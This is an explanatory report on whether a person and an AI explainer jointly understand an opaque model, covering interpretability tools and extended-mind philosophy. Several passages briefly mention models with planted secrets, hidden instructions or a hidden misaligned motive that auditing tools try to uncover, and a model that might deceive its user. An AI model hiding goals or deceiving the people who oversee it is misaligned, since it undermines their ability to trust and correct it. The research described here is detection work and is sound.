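# Whether a person and an AI tool can jointly understand an opaque model, and how to test it

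## What does it mean to understand an opaque model, and how do AI systems help explain one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the rules that the network follows, and they usually cannot work out those rules by reading the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover the rules. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word broadly, for any effort to explain how an AI system works in a way people can follow.

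Since 2023, researchers have given a growing share of this work to other AI systems, which inspect a network and describe its parts in English. This gives a person who could not follow the network alone a readable account of it, but the account comes from a second system that is just as hard to follow. Does the person, or anyone, now understand the network? In this report, the *target network* is the opaque network someone is trying to understand, and the *explainer* is the AI system that explains it. The *epistemic subject* is whoever or whatever has the knowledge or understanding in question.

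In an invented case, a lender screens loan applications with a language model that it has retrained on its own past decisions. The model reads a form with thirty fields, such as income, debts, time in the present job and date of the last house move, and outputs "accept" or "reject". An analyst at the lender has to find out when it rejects people. She can read thousands of old decisions and print out the model's weights, but the weights are of no use to her. She spends an afternoon with an explainer that has access to the model's internals and answers questions in English. By evening, her account is that the model rejects applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income, or 25 per cent if they have moved house within the past year. Suppose this account is right about nearly every application.

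### Opacity depends on who is looking

A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything epistemically relevant about the process. This usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in 2009. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies it to neural networks.

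Opacity in this sense depends on the agent and the time. The loan network can be less opaque to the analyst at six than it was at noon, and it can be opaque to her but not to an agent with more patience or better instruments. The definition is also strict, because the agent must know everything relevant. The analyst's two limits leave out almost everything that happens between the form and the verdict, so on a literal reading the network is still opaque to her in the evening. It stops being opaque only if "relevant" means relevant to her question about rejections.

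Buijsman and Durán say that neural networks are opaque because a typical network has millions of weights, the largest have trillions, and nobody can follow the automated training process that sets them. Humphreys argued, more radically, that an epistemology built around human capacities is no longer viable, because science now depends on methods that exceed those capacities. If he is right, X need not be a person working alone.

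Researchers disagree about how much of today's AI models people can understand. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that older evidence of hopelessly tangled neurons was misread. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, but it turned out to track a V shape found in both. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. Both sides could be partly right, since neurons may be easy to understand once examined even if very few have been.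 Cammarata's programme relies on running experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the examining, so the optimistic view needs explainers as much as the pessimistic one does.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They expect it may widen as models grow.

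### The network and the thing it predicts

The analyst's account explains why the network rejects people, not why people fail to repay loans. Recent movers may be good borrowers whom the network rejects because of some accident in the old decisions.

Buijsman and Durán distinguish process explanations (how a model arrived at a prediction) from phenomenon explanations (why the predicted thing happens), a distinction they take from Srećković, Berber and Filipović. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that explaining the phenomenon depends mostly on the level of link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her example of low link uncertainty is a network that classifies moles from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to disease, so the patterns the network picks up may teach them something, even if much of how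 it works stays hidden.

Sullivan also uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move away when more than 70 per cent of their neighbours belong to another group. The model explains the same thing whether Schelling ran it on a checkerboard or a computer. Räz and Beisbart object that everybody knows the rule in Schelling's model because he wrote it, whereas nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows. The objection looks sound, and it gives the process question some priority, because it is hard to say which real-world pattern a network has learned without some idea of what the network is doing. The analyst's problem is the process question. She is trying to understand the network, and she could succeed while learning nothing about borrowers.

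### More than a stock of true sentences

The analyst could memorize the explainer's account and recite it. She would then have a true statement about the network, and perhaps even knowledge, but most philosophers would hesitate to call this understanding.

She might lack *grasping*, which means seeing how facts and principles connect, well enough to apply them and to answer what-if questions. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, starts from the common idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. It then draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who explains this "seeing" as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can say which changes to one part would alter another part and which would not.

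The loan network rejects an applicant who spends 30 per cent of her income on debts and moved house eleven months ago. If she applies again in two months with the same debts, the network will accept her, because the 25 per cent limit will no longer apply and she is under the 40 per cent one. If her debts had been 45 per cent of her income, neither waiting nor never having moved would have helped. An analyst who can work out both outcomes has connected the two limits to each other. Memorising the limits may not be enough to work out even the first outcome.

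Understanding also comes in degrees. An analyst who has noticed the 40 per cent limit but not the effect of moving understands the network somewhat. An analyst who knew about both, and could say which training data produced the effect of moving, would understand it better. Chen and colleagues give the example of Newton's laws of motion, which go deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because one can derive Kepler's from Newton's.

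Two philosophical disputes matter for AI explainers. The first is whether understanding is *factive*, meaning that the representations that make it up must be true. Opponents of this view point out that physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes, which do not exist. Factivists reply that the false part of an idealisation never does the explaining. This dispute matters in practice because current explainers produce text that gets the themes right but many details wrong. The second dispute is whether understanding requires consciousness. Some recent writers hold that it involves something like conscious imagining. On that view, a machine without experience cannot understand anything, and it is harder to see how a person and a machine could understand something as one unit.

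### "S understands T"

Arguments about who understands what easily go wrong when the parties have different subjects or targets in mind. Chen and colleagues propose that every claim of understanding should take the form "S understands T", with both S and T specified. S is a system, such as a general class of models, one particular trained model, a model with internet access, or a human and a model together. T is the target, which should be no broader than the evidence supports. For example, "The analyst understands when the loan network rejects applicants" is a much narrower claim than "The analyst understands the loan network", and an afternoon's work could be enough to support it.

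The word "understand" also needs defining, and the review offers a useful pair of imaginary programs for this. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION uses the Newtonian formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $d$ is the distance, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is correct for 83 per cent of the inputs and EQUATION for 76 per cent. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, while LOOK-UP's entries come from real falls through air.

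Two invented scientists disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, arguing that performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION, because its formula captures something about how the data came about that is at best implicit in a table. They agree on every fact about the two programs, so their disagreement is about what understanding is.

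On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as representations, algorithms or perhaps a mental model of the target. EQUATION explicitly represents distance as dependent on time and LOOK-UP does not, so the comparison favors Dr Decode. On this account, a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding. It is hard to say which internal properties count and to find out whether a system has them. Another problem is inert knowledge. If a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the student kept misapplying it, few teachers would say the student understood it.

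On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in the performance itself, or in the general ability behind it. When given a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION returns a good answer and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An ability-based account that includes new cases can therefore also prefer EQUATION, so its focus on performance need not favour Dr Benchmark. The account's weakness is the inference from a finite set of observed answers to a general ability. Success at predicting falls in a vacuum might show understanding of falling objects, or only of falling objects in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues add that either account can include further requirements about how a system acquired its model or ability, or about subjective experience.

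The same ideas apply to people trying to understand machines, as the review points out. The analyst's archive of old decisions is a LOOK-UP for the loan network, and her two limits are an EQUATION. The archive may well be more accurate than the limits on old applications, since the limits are only nearly right, but it is useless for new applicants. Someone taking a model-based approach would ask whether she has built a mental model of how the network decides. Someone taking an ability-based approach would ask whether she can answer what-if questions about the network, or would measure her simulatability score, which is how well she predicts its outputs on new inputs.

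Neither account covers the case where the ability depends on an instrument on her desk. Suppose she gives excellent answers by passing every question to the explainer and copying out its replies. She then resembles the person in John Searle's Chinese Room, who produces correct Chinese replies by following a book of instructions, without understanding any Chinese.

### From neuron labels to research agents

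How does an explainer get from numbers to English in the first place? When a network processes an input, each of its neurons takes a numerical value, its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives pieces of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), together with the neuron's activation on each token. It proposes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
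2. GPT-4 then receives the description without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The closer the match, the higher the description's score.

OpenAI's announcement of the same title covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI also pointed out that a description captures only a correlation between text and activation. It leaves out the mechanism that produces the activation and the neuron's effect later in the model.

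*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron becomes active on all the texts that fit its description and no others. The second checked whether intervening on the neuron changes the network's behaviour in the way the description implies. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

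The scoring step gives a description a high score when GPT-4 can predict activations from it. No part of the procedure measures whether the loan analyst could use the description, a further limitation that later methods share.

Bills and colleagues fixed the experiments in advance and let the AI interpret the results. Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues then built agents that choose the experiments themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent agent of this type, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one job, and the agent's task is to say what each component of a known circuit does. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. For example, it can replace a component's output with the output from a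 different input and see how the network's answer changes. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds before settling on a description.

On six circuits that human experts had already analysed, the agent's descriptions came fairly close to the experts'. A simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and answered in a single step also came fairly close, and letting the agent run its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

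Haklay and colleagues also doubt that agreement with experts is good evidence that an explanation is correct. One published analysis labelled a component a "previous-token head", which should attend mainly to the preceding token. The component attended most to that token in only 42 per cent of 150 test passages, so the experts' label may be wrong. Claude also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one circuit, and it could infer others from superficial cues. An explainer can therefore give the accepted answer without deriving it from the network. Any language model could likewise tell the analyst that "lenders' models penalise high debt" without inspecting her model.

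### Systems that answer questions about activations

The newest explainers take activations as direct input, the way an ordinary chatbot takes text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about the activations of another model. First the researchers run the target network on some input and save its activations, each of which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Next they write a prompt for the oracle with a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Inside the oracle, at each placeholder, they add the saved vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

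$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle then writes its answer. It is trained on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the saved activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the two models are the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

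Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, the target network hints at a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. In another, where the network follows a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle is still wrong about four times out of five in the first test, and it rarely indicates when it might be wrong. It was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little to go on. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the oracle gives answers without exposing any mechanism behind them. An analyst could ask whether the network has registered that an applicant moved recently and get "yes", with no way to trace the reply back. A "no" would be even weaker evidence because, as *When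 Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses, a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words.

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It starts with two copies of the target network. One, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation into a paragraph of English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the paragraph and learns to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the greater the reward for the verbaliser. The method follows the 2023 loop of describing, predicting from the description and scoring the match, but uses the score to train the system that writes the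 descriptions.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average of all activations. Guessing the average every time gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The systems begin at 0.3 to 0.4, after some preparatory training on text summaries, and end at 0.6 to 0.8.

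This objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the paragraph indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the paragraph (and "habit" to "house", "carrots" to "cheese"), rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and used the difference to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In another test, an AI agent acting as auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing that model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and under 3 per cent without it.

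The paragraphs also contain a lot of made-up detail. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, the explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour and also contain more unsupported detail. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can hurt performance on some auditing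 tasks.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a deeper objection. A successful reconstruction shows that the paragraph holds enough information to recreate the activation, but not that it describes what the activation *does*. In the loan case, the text "applicant rents, moved in March, works as a nurse, debts at 30 per cent" might pick out one activation among millions and still not show the analyst which of those facts led to the rejection. The rabbit experiment partly answers this objection, because editing the words did change the output. But it covers only one couplet, and the nudge failed about as often as it succeeded.

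Explainers may soon no longer need special access to activations. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, read and modified a machine-learning model's raw weights, supplied as plain text.

### An experiment close to the loan case

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the example of the invented analyst. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from forms with ten named fields. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to state a confident false rule about fields the decision doesn't use. An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without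 the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on ninety more forms.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that looks inside them. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that estimate how strongly each field influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known techniques gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think those techniques mostly detect which fields and values are on the form, and much less which of them drive the decision. Critics see the same gap between identifying and explaining in the autoencoders.

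Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new form and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $A_0$ for the best accuracy anyone could reach on new forms from $D$ and $V$ alone, and $A_1$ for the best accuracy with the tool's output $W$ as well. Then

$$A_0 \;\le\; A_1 \;\le\; A_0 + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

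The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has all the other information. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot improve the best possible predictions of that decision, however much it reveals about the network's internals.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, but the experiment used two OpenAI models as predictors. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule and GPT-4.1 applied it. No person had to understand anything, so the 3 to 5 points measure how much the tools help another machine.

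### Explainers that teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for making the user part of interpretability again. It defines *agentic interpretability* by three properties: the model assists the user proactively, without waiting for the right question; the exchange runs over several turns; and each side builds a mental model of the other. The model tracks what the user knows and where the user is confused, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. The paper compares this to teaching, where success depends on what the student comes to understand. It contrasts the approach with "inspective" methods, which open up the network and produce an artefact such as a circuit diagram or a list of important inputs.

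In the loan case, a teaching explainer would do more than state the two limits. If the analyst kept forgetting about house moves, it would ask her for a prediction about the applicant with debts at 30 per cent before giving the answer. The analyst's explainer is separate from the model it explains, whereas the main proposal, by Kim and colleagues, mostly concerns a language model that helps people understand itself.

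Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. A conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a network, and it depends on a cooperative model, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work where a model might deceive. Evaluation is also hard because the human is, in their word, "entangled" in the loop. The user's replies help determine what the explainer does next, which makes it difficult to rerun a session under controlled conditions. The paper argues for a research programme using hypothetical examples and does not measure what users learned.

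### Four candidates

By the end of the afternoon, the analyst can use the explainer to say what the network will do with almost any application, and what it would have done if the applicant had moved later or owed less. Somebody or something seems to understand under what conditions the network rejects people, and there are four answers to who or what that is.

The simplest answer is that the analyst understands the model. She learned about it from the explainer, as she might have from a colleague or a textbook, and the understanding is now in her head. This fits the view that cognition may depend heavily on tools but stays inside the person.

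The second answer is also that the analyst understands the model, but with part of her understanding located in the explainer, much as part of a person's memory might be in a well-kept notebook. Philosophers who hold this view can speak of *extended understanding*, which belongs to a person even though external tools partly realise it.

According to the third view, the epistemic subject is the *joint system*, the analyst and the explainer working together as one unit. The analyst supplies the questions, the purpose and some judgement about the replies, and the explainer supplies access to the network. The understanding belongs to the pair, even if neither member has it alone.

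The last answer is that nobody understands. The explainer produces sentences that happen to be accurate, the analyst passes them on, and at no point does anyone grasp how the two limits fit together. (One might add that the explainer could understand the network all by itself. That depends on what machines can understand at all, and it would leave the analyst no better off.)

All four answers fit everything the analyst and the explainer got right that afternoon. Their implications start to differ the next morning, when the explainer is offline, her notes are on its server, and a colleague asks her about an applicant who moved in June.

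## Can understanding extend beyond the head?

With the explainer offline, the loan analyst can't answer her colleague's question about the applicant who moved in June. Perhaps she never understood the network, and only had access to a tool that supplied answers. Or perhaps she understood it, and the outage has removed part of her understanding, as a head injury might. Philosophers have defended claims like the second since 1998, about much simpler tools than AI systems. The best-developed examples are a notebook and a sheet of paper.

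### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. The player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button that rotates it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time it takes to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, also found that players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, which suggests that its work should count too.

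According to the parity principle, something outside a person's head is part of a cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside the head.

But a process is different from a mental state, such as a belief. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the argument about processing from a more contentious argument that a particular belief can lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers use the story of Otto and Inga to make this second argument.

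Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, just as people go on believing most things while thinking about something else. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Suppose Otto had a physically identical twin who had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin would walk to 51st Street, and the two men would have different beliefs despite having identical brains.

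Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook. They reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of almost everything he does, and that nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory. They also don't think it matters that Otto can lose the notebook or leave it behind. On their view, he keeps his belief about the address when he showers without the notebook, just as Inga keeps hers while she sleeps.

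Under what philosophers now call the *glue-and-trust conditions*, a tool counts as part of someone's mind only if it is reliably available, easily accessible and automatically endorsed. Otto's notebook meets these conditions. He rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. Otto also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers hesitate to require this because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually skilled with it, reliant on it and trusting of it.

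### Barbara's sheet of paper

Otto's notebook stores an answer, but a person can have the right answer without grasping it. In *Where is the understanding?* (2015), Toon therefore looks for a case where the grasping itself happens partly outside the head.

Tom is watching planes take off with Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, and asks her why planes experience Dutch roll, a swaying motion that occurs in turbulence. A crosswind might swing the plane's nose to the left, which gives the right wing more lift and tips the plane to the left. The plane then sways back, and the cycle repeats with smaller and smaller swings. The full equations cover a page of the lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT.

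Barbara remembers the theory and the relevant facts about the plane, but she can't put them together in her head. She writes some simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane, draws arrows to show how it will move, and sketches its position a moment later. She can explain the motion with the page in front of her, but without it she might not be able to say even roughly how changing one quantity would affect the others.

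Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Barbara understands Dutch roll.
2. To understand something, a person must know the relevant facts and principles and also grasp how they connect.
3. Barbara grasps the connections by writing, drawing and inspecting what is on the page, and she can't do it any other way.
4. When someone's thinking runs through an outside object like this, the object is part of what realises the thinking.
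5. So Barbara's understanding of Dutch roll is partly on the paper.

Toon supports the first step by appealing to ordinary speech, since hardly anyone would hesitate to say that Barbara understands. Recent writers on understanding agree on the second. The third is stipulated in Barbara's story, and Toon accepts that only empirical work could show how many scientists are like her.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, the general thesis of extended cognition, which Toon adopts without trying to prove. Barbara doesn't carry her page around with her as Otto does his notebook. To account for this difference, Toon borrows Robert Wilson and Andy Clark's idea that people put together temporary systems of brain, body and tools for a particular task, and often use the same kind of system again next time. One of their examples is a crossword solver who always uses a pencil to jumble the letters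 of an anagram.

Toon argues separately for extended understanding because he thinks it would be too quick to infer it from Otto's extended belief. Clark and Chalmers set out to show that some mental states extend in some easily imaginable circumstances. Even if they are right about Otto's belief, it remains open which other states extend, and how often. There may also be reasons why understanding in particular doesn't extend. For example, it often comes with a feeling of insight, which nobody attributes to a sheet of paper.

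### Does she really understand?

Flatly denying that Barbara understands isn't very convincing. Toon points out that nobody says a woman can't do arithmetic because she needs a pencil. At most, they say she can't do *mental* arithmetic. He adds that scientific theories and data are so complicated that most scientists probably depend on paper or screens, so if understanding had to be unaided, scientists would understand much less of the world than people think. A sceptic could accept that implication, but would still have to explain why relying on a prop rules out understanding when it doesn't rule out doing arithmetic.

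Barbara may be following a recipe. People can get through long division or a tax form by rote, with no idea why the steps work. Toon replies that someone working by rote is lost when the circumstances change, but Barbara may not be. If Tom asks what would happen if the wings were swept back like a military jet's, she can apply the principles to the new shape, again with pen and paper. People can also memorise a recipe and follow it without any props, so working by rote is separate from working on paper.

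This is probably Toon's best reply, because it supports the claim that Barbara understands without relying on intuitions about paper. It also limits what her case can prove. An analyst who copies out the explainer's answers will also get what-if questions right, but she does the same thing whatever the question, whereas Barbara has to decide which equation applies to the new wing and which terms are small enough to cross out.

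Toon argues that drawing helps Barbara solve the problem, rather than only helping her explain it to Tom. He compares it to multiplying 567 by 843, which few people can do mentally. On paper, the problem breaks up into small tasks, such as multiplying 3 by 7 and keeping the columns straight, so writing is part of doing the calculation. Toon is clearly right about Barbara, because his story stipulates that she fails without the page. It would take an experiment to find out whether the same is true of real engineers. A simple one would have them work on a problem alone, so that they had nobody to communicate with, and compare how they did with and without paper.

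### Before and after she writes

Barbara learned about Dutch roll in a lecture years ago. A critic might say that she has forgotten the explanation and is working it out again on paper. In that case, the paper helps her *regain* understanding, but the understanding itself is still in her head.

Toon thinks this would prove too much. If Tom had asked the easier question of why planes fly at all, Barbara might have paused, pictured a wing and seen in her head how the lift arises. Nobody would conclude from the pause that she hadn't understood flight until then. That would imply that people stop understanding things whenever they stop thinking about them. Barbara may start writing at once, but someone who needs half an hour to come up with the answer is a more doubtful case, whether they spend it writing or staring at the ceiling.

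The reply works, but it makes another objection harder to answer. If Barbara understood Dutch roll before Tom asked, she understood it before she had written anything. An anonymous referee suggested to Toon that she first has an implicit understanding, which is a disposition to grasp Dutch roll in suitable circumstances, and ends up with an explicit understanding, which is the grasp itself. Both could be internal. The paper she wrote on would then be one of the circumstances, like the oxygen in the room, and she could throw it away once she grasped Dutch roll.

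Toon responds by asking why anyone should assume that the contents of the page are ever copied into Barbara's head. If she can't hold the equations in mind, that may never happen, and her grasp lasts only while she is working with the page. That seems fair, though it will vary from person to person. One engineer might still be able to answer questions after putting the page away, while another might not.

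It is less clear that Toon has an answer about the disposition. Otto's entry was already in his notebook before he looked it up, whereas Barbara's paper was blank or not yet bought. When she walked into the airport, she had her training and easy access to paper. Toon suggests that people overlook paper's role because it is so easy to get. But easy access doesn't make paper part of her understanding, any more than it makes oxygen part of it. Toon makes a good case that Barbara's grasping is partly on the page while she works, but a much weaker one that the understanding she carries around with her is partly outside her head.

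That leaves the feeling of insight, the "aha!" when everything falls into place. People have such feelings in their heads or bodies, so if the feeling is part of understanding, that part has to be internal. Toon follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in distinguishing the act of grasping from the experience that goes with it. The grasping can then extend beyond the person while the experience stays inside. Clark and Chalmers similarly accept that experiences may depend only on what is inside a person.

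The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports independent support for this distinction in Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. It gives the example of conspiracy theorists, who can get a rich sense of understanding from very bad explanations. The reply would fail only if grasping were a conscious experience, as those who tie understanding to conscious imagining may believe. Even they would need a further argument to show that the rest of the process, including the arrows and crossings-out, was not part of the understanding.

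### Tom and the online course

Tom is at his computer and has the web address of MIT's aeronautics course. The course contains all the information he needs, and given enough time he might work through it and come to understand Dutch roll, but he clearly doesn't understand it yet. If Barbara's understanding can include a sheet of paper, we need to explain why Tom's doesn't include the course.

Toon doesn't claim to know exactly where the boundary lies. He would sometimes still say that Barbara understood even if she needed a prompt card to remind her of the equations. To rule out Tom, he argues that if understanding something requires believing the relevant facts, extended understanding must meet conditions at least as strict as those for extended belief. The course is unlikely to meet the glue-and-trust conditions, because Tom can't easily find what he needs in it and won't automatically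 accept what it says if he has to consult other sources to follow it. He would also be slow and hesitant, which counts against anyone's claim to understand.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, had already described a simpler case that is harder to rule out. Anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance, get a number in moments and believe it without question. Otto would then meet all three conditions for every listed number, yet it is absurd to say that he already has a belief about what each stranger's number is. Clark and Chalmers could exclude the directory by requiring Otto to have consciously accepted each number at some point. But conscious acceptance happens inside the head. Rupert argues that if it determines what Otto believes, the inner mind is special after all, and it is more natural to describe the notebook as a tool which that mind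 uses.

Directory assistance is a problem for Toon as well. He rules out the course mainly because it is slow and awkward to use, so a quick and trusted source of explanations might slip past him. (Whether AI tools meet the conditions is a separate question.)

Toon's own account of how people come to understand suggests a better answer. He says that people come to understand a written explanation by learning to interact with its equations and diagrams in the right way. Barbara has learned to do this, but Tom hasn't. Even if the right page of the course appeared the moment Tom wanted it, and he believed every word, he couldn't use it to work out what swept-back wings would do. He doesn't count as understanding because he has grasped none of the material. The glue-and-trust conditions don't test for that, because Clark and Chalmers designed them for stored beliefs.

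### The embedded view

Someone could accept everything in the story about Barbara and still deny that any of her understanding is on the page. On the *embedded view*, cognition depends heavily on tools but stays inside the person. Rupert defends this view against the idea that cognition extends beyond the person, and gives an example. A man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He could search a detailed mental picture of the room for a match with his memory of the friend's face, but it is much easier to look around for signs of life. The layout of the room saves him a lot of mental work, but we aren't tempted to call the room part of his mind.

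Rupert also challenges the fourth step of the argument about Barbara, which infers that something is part of a process because the process depends on it. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Similarly, Barbara's thinking might make no sense to an observer who ignored the page, yet the page could be a tool she uses rather than part of her thinking. Rupert says we should prefer the more conservative theory unless defenders of extension can show that theirs explains more.

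Rupert doubts that understanding can extend beyond the head, because inner and outer resources behave so differently. For example, people keep track of a conversation using internal memory. Someone who tried to do it in writing, rereading their notes before each reply, would ruin the conversation. Rupert concludes that inner memory and written records are different kinds of thing, and that a science that grouped them together would explain less.

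Some defenders of extension now accept the differences but draw the opposite conclusion. Andrada's *Epistemic complementarity* describes a "second wave" of the theory, which no longer looks for outer things that work like inner ones. On this view, tools are useful because they do what brains do badly. Written symbols, for example, last longer than memory traces and are easier to share and rearrange. The degree to which a tool belongs to a person's cognitive system depends on how closely the two work together. This view fits Barbara better than Otto, because his notebook replaces a memory he has lost, while her page never replaced anything in her head. But Rupert's point about dependence still applies, because two things can work together very closely without one being part of the other.

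Toon prefers the extended view but doesn't claim to have settled the dispute. He thinks Barbara's case supports that view more than Otto's does. People disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook, and one of the main attractions of the embedded view is that its supporters avoid having to say that he does. The embedded view has no such advantage in Barbara's case, because almost everyone is happy to say that she understands.

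The intuition that Barbara understands Dutch roll is stronger than the intuition that Otto believes the address before he looks, but it is weaker evidence about where the mind stops. The address is only in Otto's notebook, so anyone who says he already believes it must count the notebook as part of his mind. Saying that Barbara understands Dutch roll doesn't require a view about whether the paper is part of hers. A defender of the embedded view can agree that she understands it and add that she does so with the help of pencil and paper.

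Both sides can agree that she understands and that she needs the page, and still disagree about what her thinking consists of. Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, frames the question as whether anything beyond the brain is ever among the "material vehicles" that realise thinking. The two sides answer this differently even where they expect exactly the same behaviour. Hvorecký and Miłkowski, in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, argue that the difference is more than a matter of how to define "cognitive", because the approaches differ in their merits as scientific theories.

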